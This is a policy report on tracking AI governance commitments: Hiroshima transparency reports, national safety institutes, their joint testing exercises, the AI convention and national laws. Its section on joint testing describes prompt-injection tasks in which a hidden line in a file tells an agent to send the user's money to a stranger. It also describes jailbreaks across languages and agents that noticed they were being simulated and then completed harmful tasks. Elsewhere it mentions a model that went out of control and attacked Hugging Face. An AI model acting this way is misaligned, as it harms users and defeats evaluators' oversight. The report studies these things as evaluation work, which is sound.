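| Italy and the United Kingdom | None | None |
| Outside the G7 | AI21 (Israel), Fayston Preparatory School (South Korea), Infosys (India), MGOIT (Romania), Milestone (Denmark) | By My Side Labs and Fayston Preparatory School (South Korea), Criteo (Luxembourg), Infosys (India), MGOIT (Romania) |

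Google's 2026 entry is inferred from an American row on the list that has no name. If that row is Google's, 16 of the first 25 organisations filed again and 19 others joined for the first time. The remaining nine of the first 25, including Amazon and SoftBank, had by then gone more than twelve months without a new report, which is a ground for removal from the HAIP Brand.

The number of reports rose from 25 to 35, but the increase has little to do with frontier AI. Most of the newcomers are users of AI or small software and consulting firms, and Cohere is the only well-known developer of large models among them. Ten of the newcomers are French and joined in the year France held the G7 presidency. Companies from Japan, which began the process, submitted the most reports in the first year. This pattern suggests that a government can recruit companies at home when it wants to, though we can't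 tell from the list alone how the companies were persuaded.

Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have filed no reports, even though Meta and Mistral sat on the task force that advised on the questionnaire. The list also contains no Chinese developer. Mistral was one of more than 50 organisations that the OECD (2026) named in May as having pledged a report, and about 20 of those had one on the list six months later. The Midas Project found that Meta, xAI and Mistral were also among the companies that fell short of their Seoul pledges, so the reports are missing where they would be most useful to outside readers.

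### One question and two answers

The first question is how the organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic's answer, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), is one sentence that refers the reader to a section of the company's website.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI says it rates models by capability. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" needs them before the company develops it further. OpenAI also classifies risks as acceptable, unacceptable or requiring reduction, and it lists eight areas of concern, from chemical and biological attacks to misuse by third parties.

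OpenAI's answer and Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) both describe capability levels that should trigger a response, so a reader can compare how the two answers are structured. But neither specifies how capable a model must be to reach a level, so the reader can't tell which company is stricter. The answers also don't show whether any model had reached one.

Two months before Anthropic gave its one-sentence answer, the Midas Project had given its safety framework the highest grade of any company's, so it would also be wrong to conclude from the short answer that Anthropic had thought less about risk. But the answer relies on a link to a web page that Anthropic can edit at any time. Someone who returns to the 2025 report in 2028 to see what has changed may find that the link leads to text from 2028.

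The form also has a yes-or-no question on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. All three companies answered yes. These answers are directly comparable but contain almost no information. OpenAI gives more detail on testing. It reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its launch. These figures measure the effort that went into the tests, and OpenAI refers readers to other documents for the results.

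### What analysts found in the reports

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results in ten findings. Larger technology firms described more advanced evaluations and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Organisations with highly capable models had set capability thresholds for extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical markers such as watermarks. Organisations worked with governments and universities more than with civil society.

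These findings are based on what organisations wrote, which nobody had checked. The OECD (2025) went further when it announced the analysis, stating that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence showed only that developers reported taking such steps.

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others. By their count, the shortest report, from a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, was 9 pages, and the longest, from Microsoft, was 60. Anthropic's was 10 pages, Google's 28 and OpenAI's 30. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular systems and one concentrated on its models. Comparing two reports could therefore mean comparing one company's general policy with another's safeguards on a single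 product.

The study's more serious criticism is that most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out, and rarely gave error rates or scores for the safety tests they described. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation does something without prompting it to explain how. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also links the wide variation between reports to the unstructured form.

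Several members of the study team worked at the Brookings Institution, which receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. One of them had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study was published. The study discloses both the donations and the move. Readers can easily confirm its criticisms by reading a few of the company reports.

### The 2026 questionnaire

The OECD launched a revised form on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The revision had two conflicting aims, to make the form easier for small firms and to make the answers easier to compare. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has separate tracks for organisations that develop models, build applications or use them. It replaces many open questions with tick boxes, followed by space for an explanation.

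For example, when reporting how it classifies risks, an organisation can now tick a box to indicate that it requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Researchers could count these answers quickly. A separate question asks how the organisation decides that a severe risk has become unreasonable, with a note citing the Seoul company pledges. Organisations without formal thresholds may describe their general decision process instead. Governments had hoped to propose thresholds themselves before the Paris summit, but here they are collecting the ones companies have chosen.

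In another new box, companies can report whether a national safety institute took part in testing. That answer would be unusually valuable because the institute could confirm or deny it. Most of the other boxes have the same weakness as the old yes-or-no question, since ticking them takes no effort and the OECD still does not verify the answers.

### What governments have done with the code

There is much less evidence of G7 governments using the code themselves. Socol de la Osa compared AI rules across the G7 and found them highly compatible with the code's principles, then proposed steps for incorporating those principles into national standards. This compatibility does not show that the code influenced the rules, and some influence seems to run the other way. The OECD found companies using the EU's AI Act to guide how they classified risks in their Hiroshima reports.

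Governments could easily give the code some force through procurement, for example by favouring bidders that had filed a good report. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues were still suggesting that governments and large users of AI consider this, which implies that it was not yet normal practice. Governments do test models, but the agreements mentioned in OpenAI's report, between the company and the American and British safety institutes, were voluntary. On this evidence, a tracker could credit G7 members with building a reporting system and having compatible rules, but not with making the code part of their law, purchasing or testing.

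Support for the process extends well beyond the G7 through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Bogen and colleagues put at 57 countries and one region. They describe its members as supporting the principles of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. That description contains no duty to pass a law, spend money or report on progress. Membership can't depend on having companies that report, because organisations from 13 member countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, fell outside the OECD's eligibility rules. (Three of the 13 are EU states whose position was unclear.)

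The group does meet, and it adopted an action plan in Tokyo on 16 March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, an American policy centre that belongs to the group's community of partners. A tracker should treat membership as an announcement of support and look elsewhere for evidence of implementation.

G7 leaders have meanwhile focused mostly on other parts of AI policy. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, they prioritized AI adoption, especially by small and medium-sized firms, according to the summit volume *G7 France*. At Evian a year later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session, according to the G7 Research Group. In the G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), leaders gave finance ministers and central bank governors a task on frontier AI, which techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties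 on AI* (2026) describes as assessing effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. The article also reports that leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to advanced American models.

G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss the security of frontier AI again. Their chair's statement listed setting up a high-level expert group as an option, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The OECD still handles the company reports and plans another analysis of those it received by 1 September.

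### Whether voluntary reports are worth having

Supporters of the system can point out that four of the leading American developers, as far as the list shows, filed reports in both years without any law requiring it. Several participants also told the OECD that writing the report had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. A company can gain that benefit even if no outsider reads the report. But this evidence comes from organisations that chose to file, which may be the most inclined to find the exercise useful.

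The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* makes the more ambitious argument that the Hiroshima reports might gradually become a standard point of reference, as the voluntary frameworks of the bodies that coordinate the internet did. But AI companies lack an incentive that internet networks have. A network that ignores the shared protocols can't exchange traffic with the others, whereas Meta and xAI can sell AI products without filing a report.

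Voluntary participation also limits what anyone can infer from the reports. Companies with poor practices have good reason to stay out, so an average across the reports would probably make the industry look better than it is. Procurement preferences for participating companies would help, because companies that stayed out could lose contracts.

Participants in the first cycle strongly opposed ranking the reports, and those interviewed by researchers at the University of Tokyo objected to a proposed scoring system. The OECD's summary explains that a ranking could penalise honesty and deter participation. This concern has some merit, since a crude score might place a company that admitted to a failed safety test below one that kept quiet. But as Bogen and colleagues point out, a company with strong practices gains little from reporting if readers can't distinguish it from its weaker peers.

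The proposal on audits avoids some of this difficulty. Each company would indicate which parts of its report an independent reviewer had checked, who did the work, when, and what they found. Readers could then give more weight to the checked parts without anyone ranking the companies. These reviews would cost small firms more than large ones, so the OECD might reasonably begin with the few developers whose models pose the severe risks the code was meant to address.

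## Safety institutes and other bodies that governments promised

A safety institute can check some of what companies write in their Hiroshima reports, because its staff run their own tests on the models. Governments have been announcing such institutes since late 2023. An institute needs money, staff and access to models, so it leaves more evidence than a declaration does.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

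On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), a short text on testing and research. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The leaders "commend" the work of creating or expanding institutes but do not promise to create any. They express a "shared intent to take steps toward fostering common international scientific understanding" of AI safety, which "may include" sharing information about models' risks, monitoring incidents and creating tests together. They also "intend to coordinate" their efforts and report progress. An international network appears only in the last paragraph, as a "shared ambition", without a date, a budget or a list of members.

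The statement is an annex to the Seoul Declaration, which is no stricter. In the UK government's published copy, participants support one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". Almost any public body that works on AI would qualify.

Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not join the network. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that both were potential members until September 2024, when two US cabinet secretaries confirmed Kenya as the final member instead. Kenya had not signed the statement. Germany and Italy did not break a promise by staying out, because the statement does not commit its signatories to joining.

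The earliest institutes also weren't a result of the statement, because they predate it. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, noted that the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore had set theirs up since November 2023, and that the EU had created an AI office with a safety unit. Canada had also announced its institute before the Seoul summit. For most countries, then, the promise to track is a national announcement, and the Seoul statement matters mainly for the network.

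### The institutes side by side

The table covers Kenya and nine other governments. A dash means the information was not readily available in the public record. The joint exercises in the last column are the three rounds of testing that the network held in 2024 and 2025.

| Body | Announced | Legal basis and mandate | Money | Staff | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | October 2023 | Part of the science department, with no statute of its own; studies the risks of advanced AI | £240m announced in 2025; £66m planned for 2025/26, then £60m a year | Over 100 technical staff | More than 30 models |
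| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (AI Safety Institute until June 2025) | November 2023 | Part of the national standards agency, with no statute of its own; voluntary testing, with a focus on security | Up to $10m a year appropriated, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | — | Include two models tested with the UK before release |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | Part of the federal industry department; research on AI risks | C$50m announced over five years | — | Translation and analysis in joint exercises; no documented model runs |
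| Japan AI Safety Institute | Launched February 2024 | Hosted by a government IT agency; guidance and evaluation methods | — | — | Ran Japanese-language tests in a joint exercise |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Hosted by a state research institute; research and evaluation | — | — | Ran variations in a joint exercise |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Hosted by a university research centre; testing methods | S$50m for the host centre, announced in 2022 | — | Led or co-led all three joint exercises |
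| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Part of the government's IndiaAI Mission; works through universities and other partners | — | — | No documented role in the joint exercises |
| France, National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | Groups existing public bodies, with no separate legal entity | — | — | Ran variations in a joint exercise |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Created by a European Commission decision; enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | — | More than 125 in 2025, across the whole office | Ran cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise |
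| Kenya AI Safety Institute | September 2024, as a network member | — | — | Permanent team, size not published | Wrote tasks and judged answers; no documented model runs |

Many of the gaps probably exist because institutes share a budget, staff or premises with an older organisation. The Japanese, Korean, French and Singaporean institutes all do, and their governments may never publish separate figures for them. Sharing lets a government start an institute quickly, but it also lets a government claim a new institute when it has only given existing employees a second job title. An outsider would need the older organisation's internal accounts to tell whether this has happened.

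The money column mixes announcements with appropriations. In an announcement, a government tells voters or allies what it intends to spend, usually over several years. An appropriation is a legislature's permission to spend a sum in a given year. Only the US row has a clear appropriation, though the UK row has a department's published spending plan, which is close to one.

### How the UK institute grew

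The British government announced its institute just before the Bletchley summit, building on a task force it had set up earlier in 2023. By May 2024 the technical team had more than 30 researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The institute had also made Inspect, its testing software, available to anyone. In its annual report, the science department (DSIT, 2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 advanced models, and had secured access agreements with the major developers.

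DSIT also calls the institute, which is its own unit, the world's leading government capability in its field. Some outside evidence supports this. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. Companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, so this is better evidence that the institute's tests work than a government's count of models tested.

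Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that the institute would receive £240 million, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. Four months later, DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures, which were £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The four later years add up to £240 million, so the headline figure described a cut of about 9% in annual funding before inflation. According to a footnote, the money is meant to "maintain current operations". DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may not match what it spends.

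Ministers changed course a year later. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget package included another £120 million for the institute, after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. The money would raise the institute's annual budget by half if spread over four years, or triple it if spent in a single year. Until DSIT publishes yearly figures, a tracker should record the £120 million as announced.

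The government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Ministers said at the time that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's testing seems to have changed little, since its April 2024 tests already covered cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, the strength of safeguards, and autonomous systems.

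The institute still depends on voluntary agreements for access to models, and a company that disliked its findings could let an agreement lapse. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as keeping Britain in touch with developments in the US and China while treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If officials began to press for binding rules, companies might be less willing to give them early access. Legally requiring developers to provide access would solve that problem, but it would also make a research body part of an enforcement system.

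### The US institute's new name and mandate

The Biden administration announced the American AI safety institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST, it and the UK institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in October 2024. The two institutes did the same with OpenAI's o1 that December. Each ran its own tests during a limited period of access, and NIST says they gave OpenAI the findings before the public release.

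In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", in a statement quoted by TechYes. It would also investigate foreign influence through "adversaries' AI systems". That September, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Commerce Department also gave it the diplomatic task of guarding against what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

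The centre's funding stayed the same when its mandate changed. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop, an American news site on government technology. Roll Call (2026) describes the 2026 sum as "up to" $10 million. Anyone tracking only the budget would miss the change of mandate between administrations.

Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding of CAISI and more than three times the staff. The published budgets imply a wider funding gap. Britain's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News used in October 2026, or eight times the American appropriation. Transformer may be counting money CAISI gets from elsewhere in the government.

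Congress has considered a bill to establish the centre in law. The bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the Commerce Department to do so within 60 days of enactment and would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call reports that the committee backed the bill unanimously and that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The last action listed in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is the committee's vote on 25 June.

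Even if the bill became law, the $20 million would not be guaranteed, because an authorisation only permits the spending and Congress must appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, according to FedScoop. He later argued that the centre's work was urgent, citing OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

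### Kenya's place in the network

Kenya's institute shows how few resources a member of the network may have. American officials announced Kenya as a member two months before the network's launch, and no budget for the institute is easy to find. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the network's ten members did in the three joint exercises. It credits Kenya's institute with a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but found no public record that the institute has its own computing power.

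Kenya has contributed to testing exercises, but on a small scale. In a multilingual exercise in early 2025, Kenyan staff judged models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In an exercise on AI agents that July, they contributed ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, out of about 80. Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own methods. Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

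Kenya's government has people who could write a test of whether a new chatbot would help someone run a mobile-money scam in Kiswahili, and who could judge the answers. Judging by the public record, it would still need a partner to provide the computing power and access to the model, and that partner could refuse or be busy.

Canada also has no documented model runs, so lack of money does not fully explain the pattern. Canadian staff translated prompts, judged answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the documents whether Kenya or Canada chose these roles. A small institute might sensibly let a partner that already has the equipment run the models.

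There is even less evidence that India's institute has taken part in shared testing. The agent exercise included Hindi and Telugu, but India was not a member and had no documented role. AI systems acting as judges were least reliable in those two languages and Kiswahili.

### What the joint exercises tested

Members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. The network comprised nine countries and the EU, with the United States as its first chair. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that members also signed a mission statement and that more than $11 million went to research on AI-generated content. The ambition stated in Seoul had become an organisation, a better result than that of the thresholds promised at the same summit.

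The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a small joint test before their international network launched. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the three institutes gave one openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the same public tests and compared results. On school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy, while the other two measured about 95% and 96%. The teams shared code and transcripts and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer and how long the model's reasoning could run. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

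A reading test produced a larger spread. The American team scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the British at 73.3, largely because the Americans had put more effort into their instructions to the model. These tests did not measure danger, and the institutes chose them knowing they were too easy for the model. But such differences matter for risk thresholds. If governments had agreed to require extra safeguards at a score of 80, this model would have needed them under the American result but not under the other two.

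Singapore led the next round, a multilingual exercise in early 2025, to test whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the language then checked them.

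Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages, with results within about 10 to 15% of those in English. They were weakest against the tricks. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, a model would begin with a warning and then give some of the harmful instructions anyway. The AI judge missed subtle cases of this kind, so human checks were necessary. Vij and colleagues treat the results as indicative because they rest on a single run in each language and only a few human judges.

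By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that exposed the agent to hidden malicious instructions, such as a line in a file telling it to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no real money could be sent.

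Averaged across nine languages, the larger model behaved acceptably in only about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly, so a low score can reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. With 156 tasks per model in each language, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks. Seah and colleagues put more weight on patterns in the agents' behaviour than on the scores. For example, some agents noticed they were in a simulation and then completed the harmful task.

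AI judges disagreed with human judges on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and the AI judges were usually more lenient. For the cybersecurity work, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models through existing hacking tests to see which features of the setup changed the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office was one of the three.

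All three exercises were meant to improve methods, as the participating institutes openly said. No exercise tested an unreleased model or led to a decision about one. The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 went further because they took place before release, but each was an arrangement between two governments and one company. The network has kept the promise to create tests together but has published little work on monitoring incidents, another possible step listed in Seoul.

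### A new name and a narrower purpose for the network

The United States took no part in the agent exercise, which the network published a month after the American institute changed its name. But the US had not left the network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those at the July 2025 meeting where members released the results. The list does not include Kenya, which had written tasks for the exercise.

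In December 2025 members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All ten members stayed, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the name change as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treats it as part of a wider trend.

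Since then the network has produced guidance instead of tests. In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. Much of this advice addresses problems that the pilot exposed. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes published shorter pieces on related questions, and members plan further guidance, especially on agents.

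In November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025. Three exercises in the network's first nine months and none in the next sixteen is a marked slowdown. Guidance may be a sensible next step once members have learned how easily their results diverge. It also takes fewer resources than a joint exercise and can't produce a result that embarrasses a member's companies.

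### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations took longer to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue promised in the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly adopted their terms of reference in August 2025, eleven months after the promise. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members, over the objection of the United States. The institutes' network launched only six months after the Seoul statement, but it needed agreement from just ten members and could draw on staff whom governments already employed.

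The panel's task is to summarise research in an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any. It has no laboratory and no right to test models, so it is more like the International AI Safety Report than a safety institute. Its advantage is that all UN members, including most of the countries without an institute, had a say in creating it. The Dialogue is a series of meetings for governments and others. It has no expert members to appoint, so tracking it means checking whether the meetings take place and what they produce.

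The panel's funding is the least visible part of its progress. The appointment of 40 experts shows that the panel exists as more than a mandate, but not that it can pay research staff. For now, a tracker could record that the panel has been created and its members appointed, with its funding unconfirmed.

### Why "institute exists" is a poor measure

A tracker that recorded only whether a government has a safety institute would score the UK, the US, India and Kenya the same, even though the UK plans to spend about eight times as much each year as Congress appropriates for CAISI, and Kenya has no documented means of running a model. It could also understate what other governments have. It would mark Germany "no", although the country's federal cybersecurity agency works on the security of AI systems. The EU's AI Office does not call itself a safety institute, but it has legal powers that the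 British and American bodies lack.

Counting participation in joint exercises is only a slight improvement, because an institute can be an author on every report and still be unable to repeat any of the tests. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over what an evaluation tests from control over the computers, model access and money it needs. In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Others often supplied translations and judgements within a framework they had not designed.

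Adan and colleagues also studied twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa, and found that African teams that designed a test gained at most partial independence unless they also controlled the infrastructure. They admit that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. They recommend that each participant in a joint exercise have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work, and this advice does not depend on the result.

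Better measures would cover what an institute spent last year, which models its own staff ran, whether they had access before release, and whether they could publish without a developer's approval. Few governments publish all of this. Developers' documents can fill some gaps, as when they credit the British institute with finding vulnerabilities. But these credits are an incomplete record, because an institute that works closely with intelligence agencies may share its findings only in private.

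### Whether a changed mandate keeps the promise

Supporters of the renamed institutes can argue that the changes broke no important commitment. The Seoul Declaration allowed for "other relevant institutions", so it never required the word "safety" in a title. Lutnick's list of cyber, biological and chemical risks overlaps heavily with what the British institute was testing in 2024. A narrower mandate may even help an institute survive a change of government, as CAISI has done with its budget intact and support from both parties in Congress.

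The opposing argument is based on what the new mandates omit and add. The Seoul signatories described safety as a key element of responsible innovation and promised to work towards a shared scientific understanding. An institute that must also resist foreign regulation and examine rivals' models serves one country's interests more openly. The phrase "demonstrable risks" could also exclude dangers that nobody has yet seen, such as a model escaping human control, which ministers in Seoul had named as a concern. The attack on Hugging Face has weakened this distinction between demonstrable and unseen risks, since loss of control has now happened.

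Britain's institute kept testing, publishing and working internationally after its name changed, and its staff grew, so the new name is weak evidence of retreat. The American record is mixed. CAISI still evaluates models for some of the same dangers, but it missed the agent exercise, gave up its leading role in the network and took on a task that conflicts with shared rules. A tracker could fairly record the American commitment to testing as continued and the commitment to cooperation as reduced, since a single code for the whole institute would hide one of those facts.

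## From declarations to laws in force

Neither the British nor the American safety institute has a statute of its own, so officials could rename both and change their work without a vote in the legislature. Laws are harder to reverse, but they take longer to make, and it may be years after they pass before anyone has to obey them.

### Six steps to a working rule

A promise to regulate AI usually goes through the steps in the table.

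| Step | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | A text that lawmakers can vote on | AI bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, all still pending on 30 July 2026 |
| Enactment | A final text, unless lawmakers amend it | Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the state replaced before its main duties applied |
| Entry into force | A date from which people must obey | South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in January 2026 |
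| Named authority | A body that can supervise and receive complaints | Missing in Denmark in August 2026, when new EU transparency rules began to apply |
| Detailed rules and guidance | Enough detail to show what counts as obeying | South Korea's Enforcement Decree of 2026 |
| First enforcement | A demand, order or fine addressed to someone | EU information requests to AI companies in September 2026 |

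One law can be at several of these steps at once. The EU's AI Act entered into force as a whole on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, with some duties not applying until 2028. A tracker with a single yes-or-no entry for each country would have shown "yes" for the EU throughout.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, propose a more careful record. For each text, they note the date and whether it is in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory, proposed or absent. They look for the later statute, budget line or contract clause that is supposed to enforce it. They also distinguish a duty on an agency from a right that a person can use. North Carolina's framework, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but creates no enforceable right. A benefits claimant who was never told that software had flagged her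 file could not use the framework to challenge the omission.

### Signing a treaty and being bound by it

Signing a treaty shows only that a government accepts the text and may join. Even ratification creates no duties until the treaty enters into force. The Council of Europe convention on AI needs five ratifications, including at least three from the organisation's member states, and can enter into force no sooner than three months after those conditions are met.

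*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026, 18 countries and the EU had signed the convention and none had ratified it. By October, the Dutch treaty database listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories, and only the EU had ratified. The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. If four governments meeting that condition ratified in mid-January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

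Until then, no government has to set up the oversight body or submit the reports that the convention requires. Signatories have only the general duty under treaty law not to undermine an agreement they have signed. A tracker that listed all 21 as parties would overstate their current obligations.

Ratification of the AI convention has been slow but not abnormally so. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004. The AI convention would match that pace if it entered into force by about April 2027.

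### National rules in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed count of national rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task. It covers jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but enough weight to influence how companies use and sell models there. The sample includes the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru in the Americas; and Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Israel and the United Arab Emirates in Africa and the Middle East. The team chose them partly for regional spread and partly for the languages it could read, so the paper's percentages do not represent the world as a whole.

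Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They did not accept news reports or summaries as evidence. A text counted if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it responded to a risk specific to such models. From each text they extracted the provisions in four areas:

- assessing risks to society as a whole
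- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
- prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Each relevant section of a law normally became one record. AI tools helped with much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. Where a completed search found nothing, the team recorded a "confirmed absence", which distinguishes these gaps from ones nobody has checked.

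The resulting 101 texts contained 382 provisions, of which 22% were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six (4%) were binding, and only two of those, in the EU and South Korea, applied to the company that built the model. Of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, 19 set no consequence for failing to report.

Many promises have reached a bill but not become law. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require developers to assess the risks of their models. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would do the same, but Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years. Two Chilean experts told the team that they did not expect the Chilean bill to pass in its present form. One said that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings, and the government that took office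 in March 2026 has not pushed it forward. South Africa has not produced a bill. It withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, and the team found no South African text that met its test.

Others stop after enactment because they lack detailed rules. Only six of the 101 texts are regulations or decrees made under a statute, and of those, only South Korea's decree implements a general AI law.

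Schwab and colleagues say they recorded the powers a body has on paper, "not whether it has the staff, budget or technical capability to exercise them". They also did not observe whether companies file the required reports or whether authorities read them. The mapping lists 144 public bodies with a role in AI. Of these, 31 exist specifically for AI, and four of the 31 have enforcement powers. One of the four is the EU's AI Office, which has staff and has begun to use its powers. Another is Kenya's AI commissioner, an office that exists only in a pending bill.

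The team admits that the results also favor the EU, because the coding definitions come partly from the AI Act. Each section of a text produces a record, so a long guideline can add more to a country's total than a short, strict law. The mapping is a good guide to what governments have written, and researchers could use it as the starting list for a study of their actions.

### The EU AI Act since 2024

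The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds governments and companies in every member state without national legislation to adopt it, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain. This removes a step at which commitments can stall, but the Act still applies in stages.

| Date | What began or will begin |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as some social scoring |
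| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name authorities |
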